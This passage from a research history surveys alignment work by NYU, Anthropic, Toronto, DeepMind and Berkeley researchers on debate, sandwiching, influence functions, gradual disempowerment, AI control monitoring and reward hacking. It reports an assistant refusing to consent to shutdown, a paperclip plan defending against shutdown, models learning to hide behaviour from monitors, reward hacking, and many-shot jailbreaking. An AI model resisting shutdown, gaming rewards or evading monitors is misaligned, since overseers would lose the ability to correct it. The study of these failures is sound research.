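People working with the model did much better than either alone, although better prompting nearly halved the gap between the model alone and the teams. The participants learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question, and resetting the conversation between questions, helped them catch inconsistencies.

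The result is somewhat weaker than it looks in the table. The averages exclude one person from each group of five. These two people scored 84% and 89% without help, and including them would raise the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. Bowman and colleagues had a reason to exclude them, since sandwiching needs people who know less than the model, but this also removed the people the model was least likely to help.

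Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which supervisors of a superhuman system would not. Even on the MMLU questions where the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

Still, the paper did for sandwiching roughly what the off-switch game did for corrigibility, by giving a forum idea a procedure, a baseline and results for later work to improve on. Unlike the off-switch game, it came mainly from a company. Nearly everyone who worked on it was at Anthropic, and Bowman, who led it, was in the first months of his leave. Anthropic had therefore restated the problem, the first of the six things a professor can do for a forum problem, before the NYU group had published anything on sandwiching.

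### Debate at NYU

The group itself contributed to research on debate. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed this method in 2018, with two equally capable AI systems as the debaters. Debate rewards honesty only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, and researchers can test whether this holds for human judges.

The NYU experiments used questions about QuALITY stories, with the choices for each cut down to one correct answer and one tempting wrong one. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue briefly for each answer and support it with quotations from the story. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds per question to choose an answer. They could always skim the story, and in some rounds they also saw the quotations, either alone or with the arguments.

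The quotations helped workers answer correctly, but the arguments did not. About half the questions had a wrong answer that had fooled hurried readers and that careful readers had judged the best decoy. On those questions, workers scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

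An obvious objection was that the writers never answered each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They also kept only the better half of a pool of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. The arguments still made no significant difference. Bowman wrote on the forum that the group remained broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task or with such tight limits on time and discussion.

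The next attempt, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), used the same stories but changed almost everything else. Its 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from NYU's debating team. Judges could not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and certified quotations. They could question both sides and continue the debate for as long as they wanted, at a small penalty to their score.

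For comparison, the researchers used "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who has a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. This represents the worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which people reward a model for sounding right.

When the experts were human, judges were right ten percentage points more often with debate than with consultancy. With GPT-4 as the expert, there was no detectable difference, apparently because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Dishonest GPT-4 consultants succeeded only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for dishonest humans. GPT-4 was also weak at honest debate. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did and kept repeating quotations it had already used.

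Khan, Hughes and colleagues then got debate to work with models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Akbir Khan of University College London led the project, and Bowman advised it from Anthropic. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model call picked the one most likely to persuade a judge.

| Study | Who argued | Who judged | Judge's view of the story | No arguments, % correct | One consultant, % correct | Debate, % correct |
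|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | People | People | Up to 5 minutes | 74.8 | Not tested | 72.2 |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Quotations only | Not tested | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Quotations only | Not tested | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | Quotations only | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Models | Quotations only | 48 | 54 | 76 |

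Some of these set-ups look worse when judges are scored on their stated confidence instead of their accuracy. Michael and colleagues took the base-2 logarithm of the probability a judge gave to the right answer and subtracted 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who says "50%" and stops at once scores −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89. Judges in the other three set-ups averaged between −1.16 and −1.24, worse than if they had always said "50%" at once, because the score penalises confident mistakes heavily.

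### Why did the results differ?

Michael and colleagues thought their debates succeeded where earlier ones had failed because debaters always knew the opponent might expose a lie in another round, because judges could ask questions, and because judges could not skim the story. Debate also worked in Khan and colleagues' experiment, even though it stopped after three rounds and judges who could interrupt did no better than judges who read a finished transcript. The most likely explanation is therefore that judges could not skim the story.

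The studies also tested different things, so both results can be right. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who can already look at the evidence, while Michael and colleagues tested whether hearing two advocates is better than hearing one who may be lying.

Hiding the story from the judge also limits what these experiments can show about using debate on superhuman systems. They show that debate is a good way to get evidence to a judge who doesn't have it, but a person supervising a very capable system might have every line of its code or proof and still be unable to follow it. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that their strong and weak parties differed only in access to information, and that future models may instead differ from their supervisors in reasoning ability.

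More encouragingly, judges in their data became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because persuasion helped the honest side more. In consultancy, greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate. Michael and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they replaced GPT-4 with skilled people. If this held for much stronger models, debate would improve as ordinary human feedback got worse.

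### What studies since 2024 have added

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate with judges who had the same information as the debaters. With this setup, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question without a debate.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) worked out when debate does help. A strong model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model that sees the full problem and solution judges whether the solution is correct. The judge is scored on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised this score in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points depending on the models and the prompt, and had no effect in the other two.

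The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two failures, the judge summarised the criticism instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that rebuttals made no measurable difference and that most of the benefit came from one independent critique. The NYU group had put great effort into staging long exchanges, which may be unnecessary for problems like these, although Elasky and colleagues did not test whether rebuttals matter in training.

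They also addressed a weakness in the earlier comparisons. Debate easily beats a consultant that is forced to defend an answer it would not endorse. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how supervisors come to agree with AI, cites other researchers who have criticised consultancy as a benchmark. Elasky and colleagues let the lone model defend its own solution, and debate still won in three pairings.

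Michael and colleagues had also not tested judges with prior opinions. They noted that their judges started with no strong view of the questions, which were about stories the judges had never read. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides.

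Human judges were correct 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it, while consultancy made no significant difference. When groups of judges cast weighted votes, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Guessing between the two options would score 50%, so debate moved individual judges from worse than guessing to slightly better. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

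Companies would like to automate judging because human judgment is slow and expensive, but debate helped human judges more reliably than model judges. One possible remedy is to have the models collaborate instead of compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step and the judge assessed the outcome. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, and the stronger ones did about 3% worse.

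Researchers have also begun to use debate to train models, the purpose for which Irving and colleagues originally proposed it. According to a literature review by Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues reported in 2026 the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the training measure without doing what the measure is meant to assess. Kenton and colleagues compared debate training with a standard method that trains on feedback from an AI. Wells and colleagues found the same year that debate training with a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

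### Where the people and the questions went

Ethan Perez worked on the first NYU debate study in April 2022 and was at Anthropic by the time the sandwiching paper appeared that November. Bowman moved more gradually, listing NYU as his affiliation on the 2022 debate papers, both NYU and Anthropic on the 2023 one, and only Anthropic on the 2024 one.

Others stayed in universities. Shi Feng, a postdoc co-advised by Bowman and He He, became an assistant professor at George Washington University. Jacob Pfau, a doctoral student in the group, took on its question about generalisation and worked on demonstrating how language models fail to generalise honestly, according to the NYU Center for Data Science. David Rein, one of the lead authors of the 2023 debate study, was at both NYU and the AI company Cohere. He and Bowman also gave two introductory talks on the subject at Princeton University, which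 advertised them in *AI Safety*.

Debate, which NYU studied with undergraduates and science-fiction stories, spread furthest and no longer depends on NYU. Groups in London and at DeepMind have worked on it, and Arnesen and colleagues at NYU went on to train models to debate copies of themselves, which made judges more accurate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has suggested using several judges, which Carro and colleagues tested among other things. Most of Carro's colleagues are at Argentine universities and research institutes, outside the communities in Berkeley and on the forums.

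Of the group's founding questions, the one about chain-of-thought reasoning is the one that Bowman and his collaborators most clearly stopped pursuing. Experiments showed that cutting short or deleting a model's written reasoning changed its answers less as models grew. Discussing three papers, Bowman called this, together with other results, "a pretty discouraging picture" of ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning as a means of oversight. He added that the teams involved were shifting to other work, for what he thought were good reasons.

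Bowman's own research shifted towards testing finished models. *Sam Bowman*, his mentor profile at the research training programme MATS, describes his Anthropic group as working on alignment and welfare, with a particular focus on evaluation. He has worked on the alignment assessments of Claude models, which look for behaviour such as deception and sabotage, and on Petri, a tool that automates part of this testing. In Petri, one AI model acts as an auditor and puts another through staged conversations with simulated users and tools, and a third model grades the transcripts.

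Anthropic made Petri public, so university researchers can run it on any model they have access to, but they need Anthropic's permission to examine a Claude model before its release. Examining models before release is the part of Bowman's later work that depended most on his move to Anthropic.

### Was the group always a bridge to Anthropic?

Bowman was already at Anthropic when he founded the group, so it is hard to say that the company lured him away from a flourishing one. In the founding essay he told readers to consider working at Anthropic, and he led the first sandwiching experiment with the company's staff and one of its models. Anyone who joined the group in 2022 knew that he worked at Anthropic.

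The group also did useful research of its own. The 2023 debate study took nearly a year, including pilots, and ran 413 sessions on science-fiction stories, with people doing the arguing in 250 of them. A company could have paid for that, but probably none would have made it a priority in the year GPT-4 came out. The two negative results of 2022 also came from NYU, and their titles made the failure clear. They were useful because they led to a better design for the next study. The group had several sources of funding. The acknowledgements of the first debate study list the National Science Foundation, Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Samsung and Apple.

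NYU mainly lost a senior person to bring in students. In NYU's *Advising and Admissions*, Bowman referred applicants for 2023–24 and 2024–25 to others in the group. He had earlier offered to co-advise students who cared about AI risks and wanted to use methods outside his own field. His Foresight Institute profile, *Samuel Bowman*, includes the phrase "When I was active at NYU", which seems inconsistent with the university's 2026 description of him as a current leader. His own account is probably more accurate about who does the work.

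The Microsoft money is a modest sign that the group is still active. Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, reports that the company chose 18 university groups worldwide and that the University of Washington received the same $25,000. The money comes without conditions, but it would not pay for one doctoral student for a year at most American universities. The NYU Alignment Research Group still describes its empirical work with language models in the present tense. If Bowman's dates are right, He He and Mengye Ren have had most of the responsibility for the group since 2024. As assistant professors, they lack the job security that made his leave easy to take.

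## What did Roger Grosse, David Duvenaud and Anca Dragan carry between campus and company?

Bowman left his NYU group largely to colleagues. Grosse and Dragan kept their professorships alongside their company jobs, and Duvenaud returned to his. If dividing a career between a university and a company can keep alignment research going at universities, these three researchers' publications should show it.

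Grosse's case is the easiest to follow because he took a mathematical tool, the influence function, from the university to Anthropic. He used it there to trace a model's answers back to its training documents. An influence function estimates how the model's output would change if one training example counted for more.

### Influence functions, from the idea to the formula

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to check whether a few data points were distorting their results, and Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017. The direct way to measure a document's effect on a model is to retrain the model with an extra copy of the document and compare the two versions, which takes a full training run for each document.

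Calculus gives a cheaper estimate. Training sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so as to minimise its average loss, a measure of error, over all the examples. If one example z gets a little extra weight, the best parameters shift slightly. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the resulting effect on an output f as

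influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

It is easiest to read from right to left.

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It points in the direction that would raise the error on z fastest, and the minus sign reverses it, because training lowers error.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which records how sharply the average loss bends as the parameters change. Where it bends sharply, the rest of the training data holds the parameters in place and one more example hardly moves them. Where it is nearly flat, the same push moves them a long way.
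- ∇f is the gradient of the output, meaning how much the output changes when the parameters do. For a language model, f is the log-probability of a particular answer to a particular prompt.

To estimate the effect of adding one copy of z to N examples, divide by N.

Suppose a model is one number, θ, fitted to nine measurements that average 10, with loss ½(θ − x)². The best θ is the average, and the curvature is 1. If we add a measurement of 20, the gradient of its loss is 10 − 20 = −10, so its influence on θ is +10. Dividing by nine gives a predicted shift of 1.11. The new average is 11, so the actual shift is 1. With nine thousand measurements, the estimate would be almost exact.

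### Why the matrix needs a shortcut

The matrix H has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Earlier researchers used iterative methods that never write the matrix down, but these can take thousands of steps for each question, and each step requires at least as much computation as a gradient. The largest model anyone had handled had 300 million parameters.

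Grosse already had a shortcut in K-FAC, a method he and James Martens published in 2015 for training networks faster by approximating a closely related matrix. K-FAC treats a network's layers as independent, which reduces one enormous matrix to a separate block for each layer. It then builds each block from two much smaller matrices, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full block has 16 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 17 million in total.

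The Anthropic study used a more accurate version called EK-FAC. Grosse (2023) said in a talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, that the team at first considered it a naive baseline, because anything so fast seemed unlikely to be accurate. In tests it did about as well as the iterative method and was orders of magnitude faster.

It is less clear what the estimates measure. The formula assumes that training reaches a single best setting of the parameters, but large networks have no single best setting, and developers stop training before reaching an optimum. Juhan Bae, a doctoral student of Grosse's, had worked on this problem with him and others in 2022. They proposed estimating instead how the finished model would change if someone nudged it to fit z better while penalising any large departure from its current state. EK-FAC approximates this quantity well. But it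 describes small changes around a finished model, and Grosse and colleagues expected it to miss larger reorganisations during training.

They also had to compute a gradient for every training passage they searched, and doing this for the whole training set would have taken as much computation as training the model. Choosing candidates by shared words took little computation, but it missed the most interesting cases, where a passage affects the answer without sharing any words with it. So they compressed the gradients for about 50 questions at a time and scanned some 10 million passages once for the whole batch.

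### Where does a model's wish to survive come from?

Grosse and colleagues studied four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. One of their questions came from a conversation in which someone told an early version of Anthropic's assistant that the experiment was over and asked if it consented to being shut down. It said that it did not consent and that it enjoyed living and learning.

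For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages shared only strings of words, such as "continue existing", with this answer. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the top passage came from the novel *2010*, in which the computer Hal seems lonely and asks its crew why they cannot stay. The second described a man dying of thirst in a desert and did not involve AI.

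The team also asked the assistant to plan the production of paperclips like a "superintelligent goal-directed agent". The plan included defending the factory against attempts to shut it down. When the team asked about staplers, the assistant did not respond this way. The paperclip example comes from a famous thought experiment about a machine that pursues a harmless goal with disastrous results, which forum writers had discussed for years. Nearly all the top passages for the largest model were about catastrophic risks from AI. Grosse described them as "LessWrong posts and things like that", many of them about the paperclip example itself.

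The model talked like the agents in the forum writers' arguments about shutdown, probably because it was imitating what people had written about such agents, including the forum writers' own warnings. Grosse and colleagues concluded that this kind of role-playing comes from imitation, not sophisticated planning. They found no near-copies of the model's answers in the training data, so the imitation was fairly abstract.

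It could still be harmful. Grosse pointed out in the talk that a model's output becomes part of the input to its later reasoning, so a model that starts out playing a character who wants to live may later act on that wish if it has the means.

The evidence also doesn't come from the finished assistant. All four models had only been through pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and were smaller than the model that gave the answers. So the results help explain how such an answer became available to the assistant, but not why later training left it in place. Grosse thought that if models ever started scheming, the cause would probably be an unintended consequence of that later training.

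The team also found that passages mentioning the first president and then George Washington influenced the model's answer about the first president, but passages with the name first did not. They got the same result with an invented republic, Astrobia, and its president, Zorald Pfaff. The finding held up when Owain Evans and others trained GPT-3 on invented facts in one order and tested it in the other. The model did no better than chance, a failure Evans's group called the reversal curse.

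### What went back to Toronto

Bae and another of Grosse's students, Cem Anil, shared first authorship of the 2023 study with him. All three listed the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Toronto research institute, as their affiliations, although the students were working at Anthropic at the time. The theory, including much of Bae's doctoral work, came from Toronto. Anthropic's Nelson Elhage built the core infrastructure, and the company also supplied the models, the training data and the rest of the engineering.

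Anil went on to be first author of "Many-shot jailbreaking" (2024), which describes how to get past a model's safeguards by filling a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour. The Vector Institute lists it among Grosse's publications, with Grosse and Duvenaud as the last two of its many authors and Bowman shortly before them.

Academics outside the company soon tested the method. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, a study from Singapore Management University, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their settings. They attributed this to errors in approximating the inverse matrix and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. More fundamentally, they argued that a model's parameters can change without a corresponding change in its behaviour.

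Better mathematics might fix the first of these problems, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) attempts this. The complaint about behaviour is harder to answer. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against Bae's target but did not retrain large models to see whether their behaviour changed, which would have been prohibitively expensive. The reversal curse provides some evidence in their favour, because in that case the estimates correctly predicted the effect of retraining.

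Grosse has kept publishing with Toronto students and company researchers. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Bae, Grosse and two others on "approximate unrolling", which follows the course of training instead of looking only at its end point. It also cites a later paper, with Sang Keun Choe as first author, on using influence functions to value training data.

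Grosse's 2024 fellowship from Schmidt Sciences supports research in the same area as his company job. It covers two problems that developers would need to solve before they could demonstrate that a very capable system was safe. One is to find out what a stage of training has changed in a model. The other is to find rare behaviours, such as carrying out a malign plan, or put an upper limit on how likely they are. Grosse also co-wrote "Forecasting rare language model behaviors" with Jan Leike, Ethan Perez and others. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) cites that paper.

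### Duvenaud and gradual disempowerment

At Anthropic, Duvenaud led a team that evaluated the alignment of individual models. His best-known work since then is a January 2025 paper, published after he had returned to a Toronto affiliation, in which he and five coauthors argue that aligning individual models is not enough.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. But the systems also need people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this matters more than anyone notices, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that did not need people.

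Their example is a cup of coffee, which people in rich countries can reliably buy because they have money, and most of them have money because they can do useful work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers want.

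People can lose influence over companies and governments without any machine rebelling. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions will lose to one that doesn't. People will also stop training for jobs that they expect machines to take, which speeds up the change. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies needs its citizens' consent less. Voters might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but by then the companies will be using their wealth to influence it.

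In the milder version, people stay rich but lose their influence over the economy's direction. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a nominally wealthy world. Kulveit and colleagues call this an existential catastrophe and say that nobody has a plausible concrete plan for preventing it.

A sceptic could reply that if AI systems do what people want, people can tell them to look after human interests. Citizens with good AI advisers might see the danger coming and vote to tax and redistribute. "Gradual Disempowerment" answers that competition punishes whoever holds back, and that governments protected workers in the past partly because they needed them. The outcome then depends on whether a state would go on protecting people it had no use for. No historical case settles this. States do look after some people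 who will never work or pay taxes, but they do so with the support of voters who still matter to them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection, that the scenario, like other gradual accounts, assumes AI progress continues uninterrupted while human influence declines. This is a real weakness, because chip factories and data centres depend on the same economies and governments that, in the scenario, stop depending on people. A severe enough disruption to them might slow the technology down, though a slowdown caused by social breakdown would be little comfort.

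Duvenaud's return gave the university back a senior researcher, and he brought a problem that economists and political scientists can work on without access to any model. Like "The Off-Switch Game", the paper mixes academic economics with ideas from the blogs, such as Scott Alexander's suggestion that some AI systems might effectively own themselves, but it has no theorem or experiment. Somebody who had never worked at Anthropic could have written it, and five of its six authors gave no company affiliation. The tests that Duvenaud's team had run on the company's models would have been much harder to bring back to campus.

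### Dragan's organisation at Google DeepMind

Dragan had more people to direct than either of the others. Google DeepMind formed its AI Safety and Alignment organisation in 2024, with her at the head, from existing safety teams and some new ones. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, set out its structure. One team made the current Gemini models safe, and another, Voices of All in Alignment, worked on how to align models when people's values differ. The AGI Safety and Alignment team dealt with existential risk. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.)

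The AGI team nearly doubled, growing by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% by the following summer. In a comment on the forum version of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, one of its authors put the number of people at between 30 and 50, depending on who was counted.

Shah, Farquhar and Dragan posted that version, a report on their team's work, on the Alignment Forum on 20 August 2024. Eight years earlier, Dragan had helped turn a question from this circle into a conference paper.

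Some of the people had made the same move. Rohin Shah, who helped Dragan lead the AGI work, took his doctorate at Berkeley and joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI in his fourth year, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*. He worked there on systems that learn to assist people without knowing at first what they want. The off-switch game starts from the same uncertainty. Dragan was one of the centre's principal investigators, according to her earlier conference biography.

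The organisation's main public statement is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a long plan that concentrates on two dangers: misuse, where a person uses an AI system to cause harm, and misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Dragan is the last of the plan's 30 authors.

Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that does not have bad goals, using AI to help people judge its work and looking for situations where its good behaviour might break down. The second assumes that the first has failed, so engineers treat the model like an employee who may be a spy, restricting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. They warn against using the monitor's alarms as a training signal, since the model might learn to hide the bad behaviour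 rather than stop it.

The plan depends on some large assumptions. Shah and colleagues see nothing in current methods that would stop AI at the human level, and they find it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030. They also assume that abilities will grow roughly in step with the computing power and research that go into them, so that developers can test each defence before they need the next. If this last assumption is wrong, much of the plan fails, because it does not try to cover arbitrarily capable systems.

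The 2030 date seems inconsistent with Dragan's earlier doubts about general AI. But Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, a company post announcing the plan, that AGI "could be here within the coming years". So she had either changed her mind or at least signed a statement of a different view.

By 2026 the AGI team had become more involved in product work. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that they used to avoid Gemini's day-to-day problems because these took a lot of effort and seemed to be poor proxies for future dangers. They now think current models resemble the ones that will speed up AI research, so they work with the Gemini teams and try to get their methods into production.

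They also returned to Grosse's question about self-preservation. They investigated one case in which a model seemed to be protecting itself and found that its instructions had been ambiguous. Grosse had traced models' talk of self-preservation to science fiction and forum posts. Neither explanation has much to do with a model wanting to survive, but future cases may have other causes.

### Reward hacking at Berkeley

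Researchers at Berkeley kept writing more traditional papers. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observed that reward hacking, or gaming the measure used in training, had no good formal definition, which made it hard to prove that any remedy worked.

A definition of reward hacking has to exclude some cases. If a designer rewards an agent for the exact opposite of what people want, the results will be terrible, but nobody would call that hacking, because the reward was never a reasonable stand-in for their goals. The definition also has to distinguish hacking from mediocre performance.

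Laidlaw and colleagues solved both problems by comparing the agent with a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as how people normally drive. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward when the agent follows the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy would.

In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars are meant to shorten everyone's commute, and they are trained to raise average speed as a proxy. With normal drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The trained cars, however, learn to block the on-ramps. This raises the average speed by keeping traffic on the motorway moving, but the people stuck on the ramps never get to work.

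The correlation fails because human drivers hardly ever park on an on-ramp, so the designer had no occasion to notice what the proxy rewards there. This suggests penalising the agent for straying from the base policy, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove how much of a penalty is enough:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here r is the correlation under the base policy, the gains are in standard deviations, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new behaviour departs from the old. If r is 0.8, the agent improves the proxy by 1.5 and χ² is 4, the true reward must rise by at least (1.5 − 0.6 × 2) / 0.8, or about 0.38. If the agent improves the proxy by 1.7 but χ² rises to 9, the lower limit falls to (1.7 − 0.6 × 3) / 0.8, which is negative, so the true reward is no longer guaranteed to rise.

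Companies already used a similar penalty when training chatbots on human feedback. The usual one, the KL penalty, compares the probabilities of individual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare occupancy, meaning how often the agent ends up in each situation and what it does there. In a simulation of diabetes care, an agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost normal when its actions are compared one by one, but the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. χ² also penalises very unusual behaviour much more heavily than KL does.

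The table gives the true reward in five tests, where higher is better. Each figure is the median of five runs at the best penalty strength.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
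| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Watering tomatoes in a toy world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent hacked its reward. The new penalty prevented this in all five tests. In the glucose test, it closed most of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic test it closed only about a tenth of that gap. For chatbots, the improvement over the usual penalty was tiny. A chatbot answers once and stops, which makes the two ways of measuring behaviour equivalent, so only the switch from KL to χ² could make a difference.

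Choosing the best penalty strength also requires access to the true reward, which real designers don't have. The theorem gives them a starting value only if they can estimate the correlation. Still, Laidlaw and colleagues expected occupancy to matter more once language models worked as agents over many steps, which is how people now use the best ones.

The idea of staying close to ordinary behaviour appeared earlier in forum discussions. Laidlaw and colleagues cite "quantilizers", a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, for agents that choose at random among fairly good actions instead of choosing the best one. Berkeley researchers added elements such as realistic simulations and public code, which these proposals had usually lacked.

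By her own account, Dragan was running the laboratory. Her biography on the conference site Underline says she is on leave from Berkeley to head safety at Google DeepMind, but also says, "I run the InterACT Lab". It names no stand-in, though it may be out of date. "Correlated Proxies" can't settle how much she did day to day, since it first appeared in March 2024 and much of the research must have come before the new job. But the paper lists Berkeley as the only affiliation for all three authors, and its funding came from the National Science Foundation, a semiconductor industry consortium and student fellowships, one of them from Open Philanthropy.

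### What each place could not supply

Dragan's two papers make opposite choices about theoretical guarantees. Shah and colleagues considered methods with stronger guarantees but mostly passed them over because they might not be ready in time, preferring defences that engineers could add quickly to existing systems. "Correlated Proxies" searches for such a guarantee. A student can spend two years on one at a university, where no product depends on the result. But Berkeley could not put a monitor on the agents that Google's own staff use, as Shah and Farquhar report having done with the company's security teams.

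Google has shared some of its work with outsiders. Shah and Farquhar count more than 70 pieces of outside work that their team advised on in two years, and the team released Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for looking inside the company's open models. But the team's recent experiments on debate were still unpublished in July 2026.

*Bergson* (2026) describes a free software library that runs many of the methods in Grosse's field on models with billions of parameters and includes the first open version of unrolling that works at scale. *Concept Influence*, from the nonprofit FAR.AI, offers approximations that run more than 20 times faster than the usual gradient methods. Anyone can apply these to an open model with public training data. But the shutdown result needed a large model, because the same question turned up little more than matching words in the smallest one.

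Small models have the advantage that researchers can afford to retrain them to check whether the estimates were right. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which used influence functions to study how language models learn grammar, did this in about 5,700 GPU-hours, which is a lot for a university but possible. Doing the same for a frontier model would mean repeating some of the most expensive training runs in the world. Universities are therefore better placed to check the method, although companies are better placed to find the interesting behaviour.

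Duvenaud's subject, gradual disempowerment, needs a university for another reason. It is a clear example of what Shah and colleagues call "structural risks", which arise from many people, organisations and AI systems acting together and which no single developer could prevent by fixing its own model. Shah and colleagues leave such risks out of their plan, on the grounds that these often call for new norms or institutions and are much harder for an AI developer to address. That is a reasonable limit for a company's plan, but it leaves the subject to people like Duvenaud, who no longer work for AI companies.

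## What did the theoretical computer scientists do with alignment problems at OpenAI?

Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak made their names in computational complexity, which studies what computers can and cannot do with limited time and memory. Barak also worked in cryptography. Neither came to alignment through the alignment forums, but if anyone was going to develop a mathematical theory of the problems discussed there, it seemed likely to be people like them.

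Little of their work at OpenAI applied theory to alignment. Aaronson mainly developed a method for watermarking machine-written text, which is backed by a theorem but has little to do with alignment. Barak joined large teams working on training methods closely related to alignment, though that work did not rest on theorems.

### What OpenAI asked Aaronson to do

Aaronson's job was to find out what complexity theory could contribute to getting an AI to do what people want. In June 2022 he listed three possible projects. The first was to develop a theory of learning for settings where a wrong question can kill the learner. The second was to define what counts as an explanation of a neural network's output and work out how hard such explanations are to compute. The third was to study scalable oversight, framed in complexity theory as the problem of how a weak agent can check a stronger one's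 work.

For that last project, the field could offer IP = PSPACE, a famous result showing that a weak verifier can check the claims of a far more powerful and untrustworthy prover by questioning it. Aaronson (2022) recalled in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that OpenAI raised such results when it recruited him. But the verifier needs a precise claim to check, and nobody has written "the AI is nice to humans" as a formula.

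Aaronson thought the older alignment work had suffered from this. He told Daniel Filan in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP that MIRI's reasoning about arbitrarily powerful minds had looked to him like "almost a form of theology", though he said he didn't mean this derisively. He thought a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or data, because researchers can use either one to find out that they are wrong, and alignment had lacked both for decades.

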